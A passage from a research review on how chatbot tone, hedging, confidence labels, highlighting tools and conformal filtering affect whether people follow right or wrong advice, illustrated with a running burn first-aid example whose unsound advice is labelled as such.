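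Contradictions therefore seem to help people reject wrong answers, but about seven in ten still followed an answer that its explanation had refuted. The size of the effect is uncertain because the contradictions arose by accident and involved only three questions, which may have been easier than the others. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often one would lead people to reject good advice.

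A reader who notices that the burn answer contradicts itself might ignore the advice about ice, but could just as easily ignore the advice about water or stop trusting the whole answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and point out contradictions, which would at least show readers which parts of the answer conflict.

### Conversational and warm chatbots

An answer's tone can affect how credible its advice seems, though it doesn't show whether the advice is right. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person chose a question from a prepared set and received false information in a style that was either more or less conversational. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but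 verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news release. People were more likely to believe the false information when the style was highly conversational.

Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people normally think of machines as mechanical and incapable of human judgement, and that a conversational style makes this belief less likely to come to mind. In an earlier conference abstract about an experiment with the same design and number of participants, they instead attributed the effect to social presence, the sense of dealing with another person. The effect of the style is therefore better established than the reason for it.

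The experiment also tested a tool for checking the chatbot's claims against evidence. Some participants had no tool, some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and others had a button that ran a check. Using the button was optional for one group and compulsory for another. Nearly half of the people who had a choice used it. Trust fell only among participants who clicked the button.

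People who chose to check may have been more sceptical from the start. The compulsory button should avoid this problem, but McVerry's account doesn't separate its results from the optional button's. All the information was false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. Liao and Sundar also asked people what they believed, not what they would do about a cancer diagnosis.

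Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested a warm tone with both right and wrong answers. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. For each person, the chatbot's first answer was right on three questions and wrong on three. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The rest had a warm one, which gave the same content with emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

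The wrong answers were close to the correct ones, as Moses is to Noah in the question about the ark. When asked which country has the most forest per person, the chatbot named French Guiana, which has more forest per person than any country but is a French territory. Participants could check the answers however they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (log-odds coefficient 0.72; e^0.72 ≈ 2.1). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting the neutral chatbot's wrong answer would have about a 67% chance of accepting the warm one's. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.1 to 3.9, so the true effect could be small or very large.

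In Yazan and colleagues' study, the coefficient for warmth was almost the same when the chatbot was right (0.66) as when it was wrong. They stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but it narrowly missed significance for right ones. The simplest reading is that warmth made people agree more with everything. That would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance, with little change in how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

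Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people answered correctly. This is not very surprising, because each question had four options, and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also did not affect whether people checked the answers, which depended mostly on the person: 82 participants visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

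The contrast between the two chatbots was also modest. Participants rated the warm one 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly friendly to them. Only seven people mentioned tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust the answers, and four of those held it against the chatbot. One complained that it was often wrong even though it was cheerful.

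Other studies of tone have had mixed results. Yazan and colleagues describe one in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

An LLM assigns probabilities to possible words before it produces an answer. Researchers can use these to measure the model's confidence, which chatbots don't normally display. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers could infer that confidence from the text.

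The experiments used exam questions with four options, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the selected questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

To compare readers with models, Steyvers and colleagues took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculated how often the right one received higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.75 to 0.78, while readers scored 0.59 to 0.60. These scores measure confidence, so they aren't comparable with the discrimination figures for following advice. Readers also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

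The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the reader. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations, which can sound more certain than they should. The other is that once a model has selected an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits that answer.

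In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

In that experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's real confidence. To see what honest hedging might do, the researchers reanalysed only the cases where the two happened to match, with "I am not sure" on low-confidence answers and "I am sure" on high-confidence ones. In these cases, readers' confidence was a better guide to which answers were right, and closer to the models' real accuracy. This simulation used existing data, so no reader used a chatbot that hedged honestly throughout.

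Honest hedging made people's confidence better placed, but it didn't make the answers they chose on the exam questions more accurate. Across these experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell from the hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one.

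A person with a burn, by contrast, can act on a warning that the advice may be wrong without knowing the right answer. If a chatbot says it isn't sure about using ice, they can skip the ice and keep the burned hand under the tap while they ask someone else.

However, chatbots don't reliably hedge where they should. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that LLMs use few hedges. In one study it describes, models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more serious or the user's wording was anxious, which is when an honest estimate may matter most. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" often don't match a model's internal confidence. Readers who take such phrases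 seriously may therefore doubt parts of an answer that are correct.

### One hedge for the whole answer or one for the doubtful claim

A hedge that covers a whole answer doesn't help the reader choose between its parts. Suppose people would follow each of the five recommendations in the burn answer 80% of the time, and a hedge lowers this to 60%. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that a hedge on one recommendation doesn't affect the others.

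| Where the chatbot hedges | Sound advice followed | Unsound advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| At the start, covering everything | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| On the ice and the advice about the doctor | 80% | 60% | 0.20 |
| On the running water only | 73% | 80% | −0.07 |

A general hedge, such as a warning that the answer may contain errors, makes people less likely to follow the wrong parts of an answer but also less likely to follow the correct parts. A specific hedge, which marks particular claims as uncertain, can help people tell correct claims from wrong ones. But if it marks the wrong claims, it does more harm than a general hedge, so its value depends on whether the model can identify which of its claims are weak.

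No experiment seems to have put a worded hedge on one doubtful claim in an otherwise sound answer. Steyvers and colleagues put the hedge at the start, and it concerned a single answer. The nearest comparison used scores and visual displays instead of words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Discrimination was 0.31 with no information about uncertainty, 0.22 with one score for the whole answer, 0.30 with a score for each step in the reasoning and 0.31 with shading on each word. These differences could be due to chance.

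That result doesn't rule out a benefit from specific hedges. The model produced the scores, and the researchers deliberately left them unchanged even when they were overconfident, so warnings could appear in the wrong places, where people couldn't use them. The questions were also too hard for most people to answer from their own knowledge.

Wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. The first-person phrase may be clearer about whose knowledge is in doubt. But according to Yazan and colleagues, people in that experiment who had the AI's help were still less accurate overall than those without it.

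### The number of recommendations

A chatbot can give its best suggestion alone or add alternatives. A list is more likely to include the right answer, but the reader then has to find it. Let F be the chance that the first suggestion is right, L the chance that the right answer is anywhere on the list, and s the chance that a reader picks it when it is there. A reader who always takes the first suggestion is right with probability F. A reader who chooses from the list does better only if:

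L × s > F

In the German trial with medical students, ChatGPT's list rarely included the right diagnosis unless it came first. Students who relied on the list alone would have had to pick the right diagnosis about 99% of the time when it was listed to be as accurate as someone who always chose the first entry. If the first entry were right 50% of the time and the list of five included the right diagnosis 75% of the time, readers would need to pick it only two-thirds of the time when it was listed.

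This applies to competing suggestions, such as possible diagnoses, of which only one is right. The recommendations in the burn answer are meant to be followed together, so a shorter list might leave out the advice about ice but could also leave out the advice about rings.

Expert readers can filter a list of suggestions, but imperfectly. In interviews described in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians who had used AMIE, a medical LLM that suggests a broad range of diagnoses, said they discarded suggestions that seemed inaccurate or irrelevant. Yet clinicians using AMIE did worse than AMIE alone, and the paper suggests that this filtering could be part of the reason. They may also have stuck too closely to the lists they had made before seeing AMIE's.

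### Order and prominence

Users of recommendation systems choose items near the top of a list more often, regardless of how relevant they are, a tendency called position bias (*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, 2026). The same bias could lead chatbot users to follow the first recommendation in an answer more than the fourth.

The effect of a suggestion's position is hard to measure in ordinary chatbot answers, because a good chatbot puts its best suggestion first. In *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, Italian physicians rated how far they agreed with three diagnoses from ChatGPT. The first, which was correct, received an average score of 4.07, the second 1.82 and the third 2.57. Physicians may have preferred the first because it was correct, because it came first, or both. Order alone can't explain the scores, since the third diagnosis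 scored higher than the second.

Researchers can separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of the item itself by shuffling the list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies how AI agents choose songs. It measures position bias by counting how often they choose each of 48 places on the list, whichever song is there. A similar test with people could list the ice first for some of them and fourth for others.

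The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that position can matter less than endorsement. When a search page listed sponsored books first, people chose them hardly more often than chance, but they chose them far more often when a chatbot actively promoted them. This may not apply to medical advice, because people with a burn may be less willing to scroll than people choosing a novel, and a chatbot that lists a treatment first may also seem to be endorsing it.

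In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own scored 8.9% better on final diagnoses and next steps than those who saw it afterwards. The trial varied when clinicians saw the AI's answer but didn't vary the order of suggestions within it.

No published experiment appears to have compared how far people follow a ranked list, a single recommendation and an answer that opens with an urgent instruction. In the burn example, the chatbot could list its five recommendations in order of importance, recommend only running water, or start by telling the user to have the blistered hand examined promptly and then give first aid advice.

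Existing studies suggest that the position of an urgent instruction affects whether people follow it, but the evidence on which position is best is mixed. Ramesh and colleagues observed that some people read the opening lines to judge whether the chatbot had understood them, while others went straight to the closing summary. Prominence may matter as well as position. Sivanathan and Kakkar found that people gave serious side effects in drug advertisements less weight when trivial ones were listed alongside them, and that large red type restored that weight.

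Putting the urgent instruction first can help regardless of what readers believe, because someone in pain may act on the first line before reading the rest. A wrong instruction could do more harm there for the same reason, for example if a chatbot opened by telling someone with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A fair test would have to put right instructions first in some answers and wrong ones first in others, and record what people did, including whether they followed the rest of the advice.

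## Do highlights, warnings and checking tools help people tell the difference?

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer can help people tell right advice from wrong, but only when the marks are accurate and people can check the marked parts. In an experiment on choosing cars, colouring doubtful numbers red roughly doubled the share of people who avoided a chatbot's mistake. In an experiment with logic questions, similar marks mainly made people follow less advice, whether right or wrong, and a plain reminder to verify the answer seemed to work better. Confidence labels on whole answers raised or lowered people's ratings of right and wrong answers alike. Marks can also lead people to trust the unmarked parts.

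### How an interface marks doubtful claims

A marking tool splits an answer into words, phrases, sentences or claims, scores each one, and colours those that score below a threshold. Smaller pieces show more exactly where the doubt lies. If a tool colours the whole sentence about holding a burn under cool water for 20 minutes, the user can't tell whether to doubt the water, the temperature or the time.

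One way to score a piece of an answer is by the probabilities the model assigned to its words. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) coloured a word red if its probability was below about 37% (a natural logarithm below −1), and pink if it was between that and about 61% (a logarithm of −0.5). Such scores are easy to produce but can mislead. A word may have a low probability only because a synonym would also fit, such as "keep" for "hold", and a false statement may have a high one.

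Another way is to compare each piece of advice with a trusted document. This can catch an error that the model made with confidence, but only if the document covers the point. The current NHS page on burns, for example, doesn't cover ice.

Checking tools can also learn from past errors. To build *U-Lens*, a checking tool from Tsinghua University, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,059 pieces of text from 150 chatbot answers and had GPT-5.4 use web searches to judge which were supported. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from signals that an LLM produces while writing. The tool uses the predicted probability that a piece is unsupported to decide which pieces users see first.

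Suppose a tool checks the burn answer and highlights two of its five recommendations. It marks the ice, and it also marks the 20 minutes of running water because official sources give different times.

| Recommendation | Marked? | Result | Possible effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running water (sound) | Yes | False alarm | Stops cooling the burn to look up the right time |
| Removing rings (sound) | No | Correctly unmarked | Takes the rings off |
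| Ice (unsound) | Yes | Correct mark | Leaves out the ice, or checks first |
| Cling film (sound) | No | Correctly unmarked | Covers the burn, and may believe the wrong reason |
| Doctor only if pain is unbearable (unsound) | No | Missed error | Waits, with more confidence than before |

The tool can't colour the missing warning against bursting the blister, because there is no text to colour.

How much such marks help depends on where they fall and how strongly people react to them. Let h be the share of unsound recommendations that the tool marks, and f the share of sound ones that it marks by mistake. Let m be the chance that a user follows a marked recommendation, and u the chance that they follow an unmarked one. If the user has no other way of telling sound advice from unsound, then:

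P(follow | sound) = f × m + (1 − f) × u

P(follow | unsound) = h × m + (1 − h) × u

Discrimination = (h − f) × (u − m)

In the burn example, h is 1/2 and f is 1/3. If the user follows 85% of unmarked advice and 50% of marked advice (invented figures), discrimination is (1/2 − 1/3) × (0.85 − 0.50), or about 0.06. Without the false alarm about the water, f would be 0 and discrimination would be about 0.18.

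False alarms become a bigger problem as chatbots improve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a tool marks 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. It will mark 16 wrong claims and 98 right ones, so only 14% of its marks will point to an error. Users who check several marks and find nothing wrong may start ignoring the marks.

### Early tests in companies

In an early field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture, 140 research professionals used ChatGPT's output to write two executive summaries, according to Fortune (2024). Coloured highlights drew their attention to possible problems. MIT Sloan describes three colours: orange for statements that might be untrue, purple for text that matched the prompt or other sources, and blue, shown below the output, for material in the prompt that the output had left out.

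*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that highlighting improved accuracy without significantly increasing the time people took. A medium amount of highlighting made people examine the text more closely with little delay, according to MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?*. But the study tested an imagined tool. Both people and algorithms produced the highlights, according to *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice*, so software alone might not have placed them as well.

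Unlike most marking tools, the blue text marks omissions. For the burn answer, a similar tool could show that the chatbot gave no advice about the blister the user had mentioned. It would help less with something that neither the user nor the chatbot had mentioned.

Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) studied how people prefer chatbot answers to be marked for accuracy in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*. They showed 104 employees of a technology company one answer about Beyoncé's films beside a Wikipedia paragraph with the correct facts. About half of the answer was wrong. For instance, it gave the wrong years for two films and called a comedy a documentary. Participants rated six ways of using colours or numbers on words or phrases to show how well each part of the answer matched the paragraph.

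All six displays raised trust in the AI system, from an average of 2.63 out of 7 to between 3.21 and 3.62, even though the answer was still half wrong. The increase may be reasonable, since a system that marks its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't. The 17 people who at first thought the answer was fairly accurate tended to trust the system less after seeing the marks, while the other 87 tended to trust it more.

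Three of the displays, all using background colours rather than numbers, also made people feel that checking was easier. Most people preferred marks on phrases to marks on single words. But Do and colleagues had written the scores by hand, so the marks were as accurate as the researchers could make them. Participants also didn't have to make a decision with the answer. The study therefore shows people's preferences but not whether the displays help them avoid errors.

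### Red numbers in a comparison of cars

The clearest benefit comes from an experiment in which people could respond to a mark by asking again. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine running a delivery business and to choose between pairs of SUVs. The better car had more cargo space for its length, so each choice depended on four numbers.

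In a first experiment, 90 people compared pairs of cars using either an LLM or an ordinary search engine. On routine pairs, both groups were right more than 90% of the time. On the last pair, the LLM often gave the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which reversed the comparison. On that pair, 47% of people with the LLM chose the right car, compared with 93% of those with the search engine. The figure for cargo space was oddly small for such a large car, but nobody who saw it asked about that measurement again.

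In a second experiment, 120 people used an LLM that was again likely to make a mistake on the last pair. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw a number in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red highlighting, with the remaining numbers in green.

| Display | Chose the right car on the last pair |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Doubtful numbers in red | 53% |
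| Doubtful numbers in red, others in green | 58% |

The colours seem to have worked by making people check, especially when the answer was wrong. Among people who asked for the whole comparison in a single query, those with plain text asked a useful follow-up question in 2 of 19 cases when the answer was right and 2 of 19 when it was wrong. Those with colours did so in 5 of 24 cases when it was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. The colours did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the routine pairs, so they don't seem to have made people reject good answers.

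The conditions were very favourable. The researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right number, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake. The routine answers also contained few doubtful numbers, which kept false alarms rare. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw colours still chose the wrong car.

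The model's confidence may not be the best guide to what to highlight. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025) describes an earlier study in which highlighting the code that programmers would probably need to edit helped them more than highlighting the code the model was unsure about.

### Five checks for a long answer

People rarely have time to check everything, so a tool may help most by showing them where to start. U-Lens lists the doubtful passages in a long answer in order of priority. When a user selects one, the tool explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check, such as a web search or a follow-up question.

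Mei and colleagues had 18 people review AI-written background material before passing it to an imagined teammate. The texts were biographies or explanations of historical events or scientific ideas. Each person reviewed one text with U-Lens and another with simpler labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. They could make up to five checks on each text, such as opening a Wikipedia page or questioning a chatbot.

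With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. In other words, about 97% of their checks landed on real errors instead of 65%. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. (These averages fit 16 participants better than 18, so the counts may leave out two people.)

After checking a passage, people still had to decide whether it was right. They judged 72.5% of the passages correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. U-Lens helped people find errors to check, but it isn't clear that it helped them recognise an error once they checked it. Both versions marked doubtful text, so the study can't show whether either was better than unmarked text.

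The choice of texts also favored the tool. The researchers used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and left out nearly flawless answers. Nearly all of the five checks found errors, so most of the texts must have contained about five errors or more. In an answer with only one error, at least four of five separate checks would find nothing wrong, whichever tool was used.

### Disclaimers, highlights and missing conclusions

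Bo and colleagues measured overreliance and underreliance separately, with both right and wrong advice, whereas the car experiment measured whether people avoided one error. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the logic advice was wholly right and half was wholly wrong.

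One group saw the advice alone. A second also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw the red and pink highlights described above. The last group saw an "implicit answer", which contained the reasoning but not the conclusion, so people had to work out which option it supported.

These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer:

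| Version of the advice | Overreliance | Underreliance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56% | 34% | 0.10 |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.27 |
| With highlights | 38% | 48% | 0.14 |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 0.21 |

Highlights reduced overreliance by 18 percentage points but raised underreliance by 14, so people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice hardly changed. The implicit answer had a similar effect. Both falls in overreliance were statistically significant, but the rises in underreliance could be due to chance.

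At those rates, highlights would help people decide correctly more often whether to follow the advice only if the advice was right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements (0.18/(0.18 + 0.14)). When most people disagree with a good chatbot about a factual question, the chatbot is probably right more often than that, so they would do better without the highlights.

Only the disclaimer reduced both kinds of error. Neither reduction was clearly significant by itself, but the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed improved significantly (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so this improvement could be due to chance.

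The advantage did not appear with the jars, where advice counted as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate. If moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as following it, discrimination was 0.19 with the advice alone, 0.21 with the disclaimer, 0.22 with highlights and zero with the implicit answer. The implicit answer left people to do the last step of the calculation, and a third of those who received good advice this way did not move towards it at all, compared with 9% when they saw the advice alone.

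The general warning applied equally to right and wrong advice. One possible reason it still helped people tell them apart is that it reminded them to reread the arguments, and a reader can check a logical argument by rereading it. Bo and colleagues deliberately avoided questions that depend on knowing a fact, where a reminder to verify helps only if it sends people to another source.

The highlights may also have confused people. Participants saw an explanation of the colours but not of how the tool chose which words to highlight. They spent longer on highlighted advice than on plain advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. Their confidence rose more after poor decisions about whether to follow the advice than after good ones. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, shading doubtful words had no detectable effect on how well people told correct advice from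 incorrect advice either.

A disclaimer may lose its effect once people have seen it hundreds of times. Bo and colleagues compare this to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. Their participants saw only four pieces of advice, so the experiment couldn't test whether the disclaimer wears off with repetition.

### One label for the whole answer

A chatbot could instead put a confidence label on each answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw a screenshot of one answer, about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. Some answers had no label. Others named sources or showed high or low confidence, in words or as a percentage. The researchers chose the confidence level without regard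 to whether the answer was right.

On a scale of 1 to 5, people gave answers labelled high-confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The label's effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers, so it changed how much people believed an answer without helping them judge whether it was right.

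A label that matched the real accuracy of each answer could help people choose between answers, but, like any general hedge, it wouldn't show them which parts of an answer to trust. For example, the wrong advice about the snake plant wrongly recommended daily watering and direct sunlight but gave the right temperature. A "low confidence" label below it would give readers as much reason to doubt the temperature as the watering.

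People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work. Someone who believed this might not check the burn answer at all if it were marked "85%". Another suggestion from the interviews was to highlight or bold the doubtful parts and ask users to check those.

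All the medical answers ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional, whether the starting dose was correct or five times too high. People rated these answers as slightly less accurate than answers on other subjects, but they were not detectably better at telling a right dose from a wrong one than at judging those other answers.

The participants rated the answers and did not have to act on them. A warning might have more effect if it led people to check the answers. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, trust in false information fell only among people who clicked a button to verify it.

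### Highlights that made errors more convincing

Some highlights mark the evidence for an answer rather than doubt about it. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had LLMs tag the important facts in a question and add matching tags wherever the answer relied on them. The tags appeared as coloured highlights so that a reader could trace each step of the reasoning back to the question.

Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the answers with highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

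| Display | Right answers judged correctly | Wrong answers judged correctly | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.8% | 72.2% | 0.51 |
| With highlights | 84.5% | 54.8% | 0.39 |

Students who saw highlights followed 45% of the wrong answers, meaning they accepted them as right, while students without highlights followed 28%. Students with highlights also decided faster, taking 47 seconds on average instead of 62. Results varied widely between students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

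The highlights showed that an answer used facts from the question, but an answer can use the right facts and still contain a reasoning mistake. Students may have taken the highlights as evidence that the whole argument was sound. The burn answer could mislead in the same way if a tool highlighted "blister" and "hand" wherever the advice repeated the user's words.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the highlights would still make people more accurate overall in ordinary use, because LLMs are usually right. By their figures, this would hold if more than about 75% of answers were right (17.4/(17.4 + 5.7)). But the gain would come from people accepting more answers, both right and wrong.

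### Trust in the unmarked text

The main danger of marking doubtful text is that people may assume unmarked text is correct. Several U-Lens users described doing this. One said they would never check an unmarked sentence, and another had not read the unmarked text very carefully. A third user instead spent extra time looking for errors the tool had missed, which reduced its benefit.

The formula for discrimination doesn't reveal this danger, because discrimination can improve while people follow more bad advice than before. Suppose people follow a share b of all recommendations when there are no marks. Marks reduce overreliance only if:

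h > (u − b) / (u − m)

In the burn example, people followed 85% of unmarked advice (u) and 50% of marked advice (m). If they would follow 80% of unsound advice without the tool (b), the tool has to catch more than one in seven unsound recommendations to reduce overreliance. If the marks make people trust unmarked advice so much that they follow 95% of it, the tool has to catch more than one in three. In that case, a tool that caught one in five would raise overreliance from 80% to 86%, although people would still follow sound advice more often than unsound advice if the tool marked less than a fifth of the sound advice.

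The danger is greatest for people who could have found the error themselves. Carla, the hypothetical user who knew to skip the ice, might decide her memory was wrong if a tool marked the running water but not the ice.

Spatharioti and colleagues found similar results whether they marked only the doubtful numbers or all of them. But they had set up the study so that the model's confidence was low when it was wrong, so few errors would have gone unmarked. To test whether marks make people more likely to accept the errors a tool misses, researchers would need to include such errors and compare how often people accept them with and without marks elsewhere in the answer. The Accenture experiment deliberately left some errors unmarked.

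An interface could reduce the problem by separating text it has checked and found supported from text it hasn't checked. In the burn answer, it could mark the advice about rings as supported, the advice about ice as doubtful and the advice about the doctor as unchecked. The user would then know that nobody had confirmed the advice on when to seek help.

Marking which sentences are supported would still miss omissions, the most common severe errors in the audit by Wu and colleagues. An answer could leave out the advice to see a doctor and still have every sentence marked as supported, and a user with a blistered hand might conclude from this that they had nothing more to do.

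## Can a chatbot remove poor advice before the user sees it?

A chatbot can remove some poor advice, but it usually removes some good advice too. Developers have tried deleting doubtful claims, asking the user for missing facts before answering, and checking a draft with a second model. Deletion makes false claims much rarer, but strict settings leave many questions unanswered, and deletion can't supply missing advice. Clarifying questions can fill gaps, though chatbots don't always ask the one that matters. Automated checkers correct many errors but tend to miss those that are hard for models to fix.

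### Deleting doubtful claims

The main method of deletion is conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to limit how often a system is wrong. It needs a calibration set, which is a collection of questions and chatbot answers in which people have marked every claim as true or false. The method has five steps:

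1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims.
2. Score each claim for how likely it is to be true. One way is to have the chatbot answer the question five more times and count how many of the new answers include the claim.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true.
4. Sort these values from smallest to largest and choose one of them as the working threshold.
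5. When a user asks a new question, split and score the answer in the same way, delete every claim that scores below the working threshold, and join the rest into a text.

Suppose the burn answer is in the calibration set and its recommendations have these invented scores out of 100:

| Recommendation | Sound? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Running water | Yes | 92 |
| Removing rings | Yes | 81 |
| Doctor only if pain is unbearable | No | 66 |
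| Cling film | Yes | 58 |
| Ice | No | 35 |

A threshold of 36 would delete the advice about ice but keep the poor advice about the doctor. The lowest whole-number threshold that leaves only sound advice is 67, which also deletes the advice about cling film. This answer therefore adds 67 to the list. An answer without errors would add zero, because it needs no deletions.

With n calibration answers and an allowed error rate of α, the working threshold is the kth smallest value on the list, where

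k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 99 calibration answers and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9, so the working threshold is the 90th smallest value.

This works because a new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, although nobody knows what it is. If the new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, that threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, the working threshold is high enough to delete every false claim in the new answer.

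### What the guarantee covers

In this example, the method guarantees that a filtered answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. This is much stronger than a guarantee that 90% of claims are true. If errors were independent, each claim in a 30-claim answer would need about a 99.6% chance of being true for 90% of such answers to contain no errors.

The guarantee is also limited because an answer that has lost all its claims counts as free of false ones. "False" means whatever the people who marked the calibration set judged to be false, so their mistakes carry over to the filter.

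The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new question could have come from the same pool as the calibration questions. A company might calibrate its filter on questions about minor injuries, but users might then ask about drug interactions. If the chatbot gives high scores to more false claims on the new subject, the working threshold will be too low. Replacing the chatbot's model can have the same effect.

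In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails. They calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and then used it on answers from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict. The drop was large for mathematics problems.

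In another test, the researchers replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones, and the share of answers without false claims fell sharply. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought that share back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty. This remedy requires a good estimate of how many such errors to expect, because the filter still missed the target when the calibration set contained too few. The test was harsh because the researchers kept only false claims that a model accepted as something it might have written itself.

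Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all questions, so some groups of questions may get less protection than others, as Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*. Suppose 80% of questions are routine and 20% concern drug doses, and that after filtering, 98% of routine answers and 58% of dose answers contain no false claims. The average is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, which meets a 90% target, but someone asking about a dose has a 42% chance of getting an answer with a false claim. Noh and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group. This requires calibration answers for every group, and a group with few of them gets a more cautious threshold, which deletes more claims.

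### How much useful content is lost

Mohri and Hashimoto's first results were encouraging. When GPT-4 wrote short biographies, fewer than a third were free of false claims. Deleting about half the claims raised this share to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers free of false claims by about 15 percentage points.

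Filtering to a higher target removes many more claims. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the older Llama 3.1 8B, both of which could search for documents before answering. With a 95% target, GPT-6 Luna's answers kept between 11% and 43% of their claims, depending on the set of questions. Between 17% and 51% of questions still had an answer.

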